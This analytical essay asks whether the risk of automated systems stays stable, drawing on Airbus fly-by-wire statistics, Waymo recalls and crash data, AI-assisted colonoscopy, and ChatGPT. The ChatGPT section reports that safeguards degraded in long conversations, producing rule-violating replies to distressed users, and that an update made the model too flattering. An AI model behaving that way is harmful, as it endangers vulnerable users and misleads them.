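Accident statistics suggest that fly-by-wire aircraft are not becoming more dangerous overall, which makes their late failures less worrying. Airbus compares these aircraft with the previous generation of jets, which have electronic displays and navigation computers but mostly conventional flight controls. These are its average accident rates per million flights for the ten years to the end of 2025.

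| | Previous generation | Fly-by-wire generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal loss-of-control accidents | 0.06 | 0 |

A decade without a loss-of-control accident is impressive, but it does not prove that the risk has gone. Fly-by-wire aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025. If they made 150 million over the decade, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is 3 in 150 million, or 0.02 per million flights. Even that limit is a third of the previous generation's rate. The decade began a year after the AirAsia crash, so it excludes both that accident and Air France 447.

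Airbus calculates that fly-by-wire aircraft have had a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the earlier generation, over the service life of both. This comparison favours the newer aircraft because they have done most of their flying in recent years, when training, air traffic control and airline safety management had also improved. Airbus itself names training and safety culture among the reasons for the general decline in accidents.

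Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, give a rough idea of how much these other factors matter. Envelope protection does little to prevent them, yet their rate is 60% lower on fly-by-wire aircraft. Airbus attributes this partly to systems that warn pilots of an overrun, but only about 18% of aircraft have them. If other differences between the generations also reduced loss of control by 60%, envelope protection would have to account for the remaining drop from 40% of the old rate to 9%, a reduction of more than three-quarters. The true figure could be quite different, but envelope protection probably has a large benefit even after a generous allowance for everything else.

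The choice of categories also matters. Airbus doesn't count an accident as loss of control if a system failure was the main cause, so a crash caused by faulty flight control software might not appear in that row of the table. Airbus also places the Boeing 737 MAX in the previous generation. This is defensible because most of the aircraft's controls are conventional, but its two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 began when flight control software acted on a false angle of attack reading. In that respect they resemble Qantas 72 more than they resemble a typical accident to an older jet.

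The rate of all fatal accidents is therefore a better measure of fly-by-wire's overall safety than the rate of loss-of-control accidents. The fly-by-wire rate is less than a third of the previous generation's. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 because investigators had not yet classified it. Including it would raise the rate only from about 0.04 to 0.05.

The counts come from Airbus, which has an interest in the result, and other organisations use different criteria for which accidents to include. The airline association IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, while Airbus counted three. But IATA also recorded no loss-of-control accidents that year.

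Butler and Finelli predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless engineers greatly changed how they designed and verified critical software. In aviation, the number of accidents has instead fallen from decade to decade, although airlines made more than twice as many flights in 2025 as in 1995. Either the prediction was wrong for airliners, or engineers changed their methods enough to avert the disasters. Their mathematical argument is unaffected, because it concerned what anyone could demonstrate in advance, and an aircraft can be extremely safe for years before its record is long enough to prove it.

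As with the defects in IBM's software, new failure modes can keep appearing while the total risk falls. Suppose a technology has one common failure mode that occurs once in a million hours, and a hundred rare ones that each occur once in a billion. Together they cause 1.1 failures per million hours. Engineers then eliminate the common one, and the rate drops by more than 90%, to 0.1. A fleet that flies 20 million hours a year will still have about two failures a year, and for a long time nearly all of them will be of a kind nobody has seen before.

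## AI systems with years of service

Waymo's driverless taxis also seem to combine a low overall accident rate with regular failures of unfamiliar kinds. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered the public rides without a human driver since 2020. Its cars injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do, yet it issued at least five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The other two systems considered here are AI for colonoscopy, where the worry is about the doctors who use it, and ChatGPT, which people began to use in ways its developer, OpenAI, had not planned for.

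### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. The cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers over the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. The table gives rates per million miles that Waymo published for the first 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026.

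| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outsiders can check them because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the underlying crash reports. The human rates come from police records, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that are never reported to the police. Without this allowance, the human rate would be about 2.7, and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower.

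Luck is also a poor explanation for the low number of serious crashes. The percentages imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 50. The record is still short for judging deaths, because human driving would lead to only about three in 270 million miles at the average American rate that RAND used.

Waymo's injury rate has not risen noticeably. Its cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, nearly a fifth of their total. If their crash rate had doubled in those months, the overall reduction would have dropped from 82% to about 79%, but it stayed at 82%.

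Waymo's risk looks stable by this measure, but the comparison leaves out freeways. It also counts only crashes, and most of the failures that led to recalls did not cause any.

### Stalled at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction. Local News Matters reports that more than 1,500 cars were immobilised.

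A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of a large power cut, but the requests piled up and the delayed replies left some cars blocking traffic. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

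A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 assistants each need half a minute per request, so together they answer 60 a minute. If 50 requests come in each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 80 come in, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are standing still, and the last will wait ten minutes.

The delays also affected the people trying to clear the streets. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes.

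The environment and the size of the fleet together explain this failure. The power cut made many cars ask for help at once, just as one storm cloud can block three probes, and a much smaller fleet would not have overwhelmed the assistants. Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they need to ask less often. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, a Waymo manager said at a hearing in March 2026 that the company could also add assistants to meet demand. A real blackout would be the best test of that, though Waymo could also simulate one.

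### Driving past school buses

Waymo's school-bus failures began with a software update. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually did so, and they also had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including buses. In its recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. The software then sometimes classified its own car, waiting for a school bus, as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on. The feature for making way had done no known harm of this kind until another part of the program changed.

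Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

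Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by January 2026. At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

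In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had counted came after the installation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period afterwards was probably much longer. If, say, there were 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the correction and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, NHTSA keeps the total confidential. The same article quotes Waymo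 as saying it has received no citations since March.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The recall that followed, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and systems dating back to March 2022. No update seems to have introduced this weakness, which had probably been there for years. The best explanation for when it appeared is that a larger fleet in more cities is more likely to meet a deep flood on a fast road.

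Waymo's trouble on freeways came from a new environment. The company opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. By June 2026 it had to recall 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, but its cars had eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November.

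California then barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's motor vehicle department said construction zone incursions had recurred despite corrective action. Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other markets too and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It issued a second recall of the whole fleet the same day, because cars had not stayed stopped when police officers gave them hand signals. Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the eleven freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not have changed the crash rates even if Waymo's comparison had included freeways.

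### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres kept doing some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In these unassisted examinations, the doctors found adenomas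 in 226 of 795 before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4%).

The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Unlike the studies of pilots' manual skills, this study includes a measurement from before the automation arrived.

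But other things may have changed besides the doctors' skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

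Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved without it before the change. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, this suggests that something else, such as workload or the mix of patients, had lowered it in all examinations. Erosion could still account for part of the drop, and could even have affected the assisted examinations if doctors left more of the searching to the AI. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability.

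Other evidence points the other way. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a "reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. Such results count against the Polish finding only to the extent that they measure how well doctors perform without the AI. A stronger test would switch the AI off on randomly chosen days for a year or more and compare the doctors with colleagues who had similar workloads but had never used it.

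If the Polish result holds up, the harm would fall on patients examined when the AI system is down or at a hospital without one. Patients examined with AI may notice nothing.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user who mentions suicide to a helpline, but after many messages give an answer that violates its rules.

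The post appeared on the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

Longer conversations bring more failures even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a chance p of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with n replies is

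1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.05% over five replies and about 5% over 500. OpenAI's admission implies that p also rises as the conversation goes on. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and hundreds of earlier messages can apparently outweigh what it learned in safety training. Tests that use single questions miss both effects.

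New uses of ChatGPT exposed the weakness. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI wrote that people had started using it for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". The software had also changed. The first version could use only about 3,000 words of a conversation, while later versions could use far more and, from April 2025, draw on a user's earlier chats.

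The number of users also matters. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company also reported that its newest model was more than 95% reliable in long test conversations chosen for their difficulty. This is an improvement, but a failure rate of a few per cent would still mean many failures if even a small share of those 1.2 million people have long, difficult conversations.

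The weakness was not entirely new. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, to five turns per session because very long chats could confuse it. The industry knew early that long conversations were a problem, but recognised much later what this could mean for a user in distress.

### What "stable" would have to mean

These cases changed different parts of the risk. For each unit of exposure, such as a mile or a conversation, the expected number of harmful events is

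R = Σ f · p · q

The sum runs over all the situations a system meets. For each one, f is how often it arises, p is the chance that the AI fails in it, and q is the chance that nobody corrects the failure before it does harm. The power cut raised f for dark traffic lights, and it also raised q because the assistants couldn't keep up. The August 2025 release raised p for school buses. The Polish study, if its authors are right, found a higher q. If people report only a share r of the harmful events, the published rate is r · R.

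A published rate can stay steady while one part of it rises and another falls, as with autopilot handovers. Someone who says a system's risk is stable is making five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The software is the same | A log of every change to the model, its instructions, filters and tools, with failure rates for each version |
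| The environment and the uses are the same | The share of each kind of road, patient or conversation, compared with earlier periods |
| People can take over as well as before | Unannounced tests with the AI switched off, or with many requests for help at once |
| People report failures as completely as before | Independent searches of recordings for cases that nobody reported |
| There has been enough exposure | Enough use of the current version to expect several events of the severity in question, if the risk were unacceptably high |

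Waymo can easily check the claim about software because it can list the vehicles running each release. Customers of an online service have more difficulty, since the company can change the model without changing its name. Unless the company offers a fixed version or publishes its changes, a hospital or school may not know that the system it is using has changed since last month.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether a system's operating conditions have changed. Suppose a car fails ten times as often per mile on freeways as on city streets. If freeways grow from 2% to 20% of its miles, its overall failure rate more than doubles, even with the same software. Separate rates for each kind of road would make the cause clear. For a chatbot, failure rates could be separated by conversation length and topic.

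Taking over also means different things in different systems. Waymo's remote assistants have to answer quickly and correctly, so a test should measure their speed and accuracy under heavy load. A doctor has to find adenomas without the AI's help. In a private conversation with ChatGPT, there may be nobody to take over, so a failure is more likely to reach the user uncorrected.

Reporting is strongest for crashes because American rules require Waymo to report them. For the school-bus violations, NHTSA acted on media reports, and cameras on the buses provided much of the evidence. On a street without cameras, probably only Waymo's own monitoring would catch a similar error. Chatbot companies use automated classifiers to search conversations for signs of harm, and a better classifier can raise the number of cases found even when nothing else has changed.

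Of the three systems, Waymo comes closest to supporting a claim of stable risk, but only for injury crashes on city streets. The rate of these crashes has stayed low while the company changed its software, its fleet and the cities it serves. This record provides little evidence about freeways, blackouts or deaths.

### Fast patches and short records

Companies can watch and correct AI systems much faster than airlines could replace probes, which is a reason for optimism. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault on more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days, less than two months after the first known case. It restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the incident. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. Engineers can also use the cars' recordings to replay old failures with each new software version before releasing it, so one car's mistake can lead to a correction for the whole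 fleet.

Waymo's record through many updates is some evidence that it handles change well. An unmodified system would have a longer record with one version, but that record would give no information about how safe the next version would be.

New faults spread just as fast. The August 2025 release reached most of the fleet within weeks, just as the faulty update to the A320's computers had reached thousands of aircraft. Releasing an update in stages limits the damage, but the early stages may not include a blackout, a flood or many school buses. Some corrections also fail, as the freeway incidents after the June recall showed.

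After each patch, part of the safety record also has to be built up again. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles a month. At the earlier crash rates, a month on a new release should produce about 12 injury crashes, enough to notice a large increase, but only about 0.2 serious ones. Even if the release made serious crashes five times as likely, there would be a one in three chance of seeing none that month.

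Engineers would need about 110 million miles on a new release without a serious crash to rule out a doubling of the serious-crash rate at the usual 95% level, unless they have good grounds for carrying over confidence from earlier versions. Waymo's fleet would take nearly seven months to drive that far, but Waymo replaced the release that had the school-bus fault after about two months.
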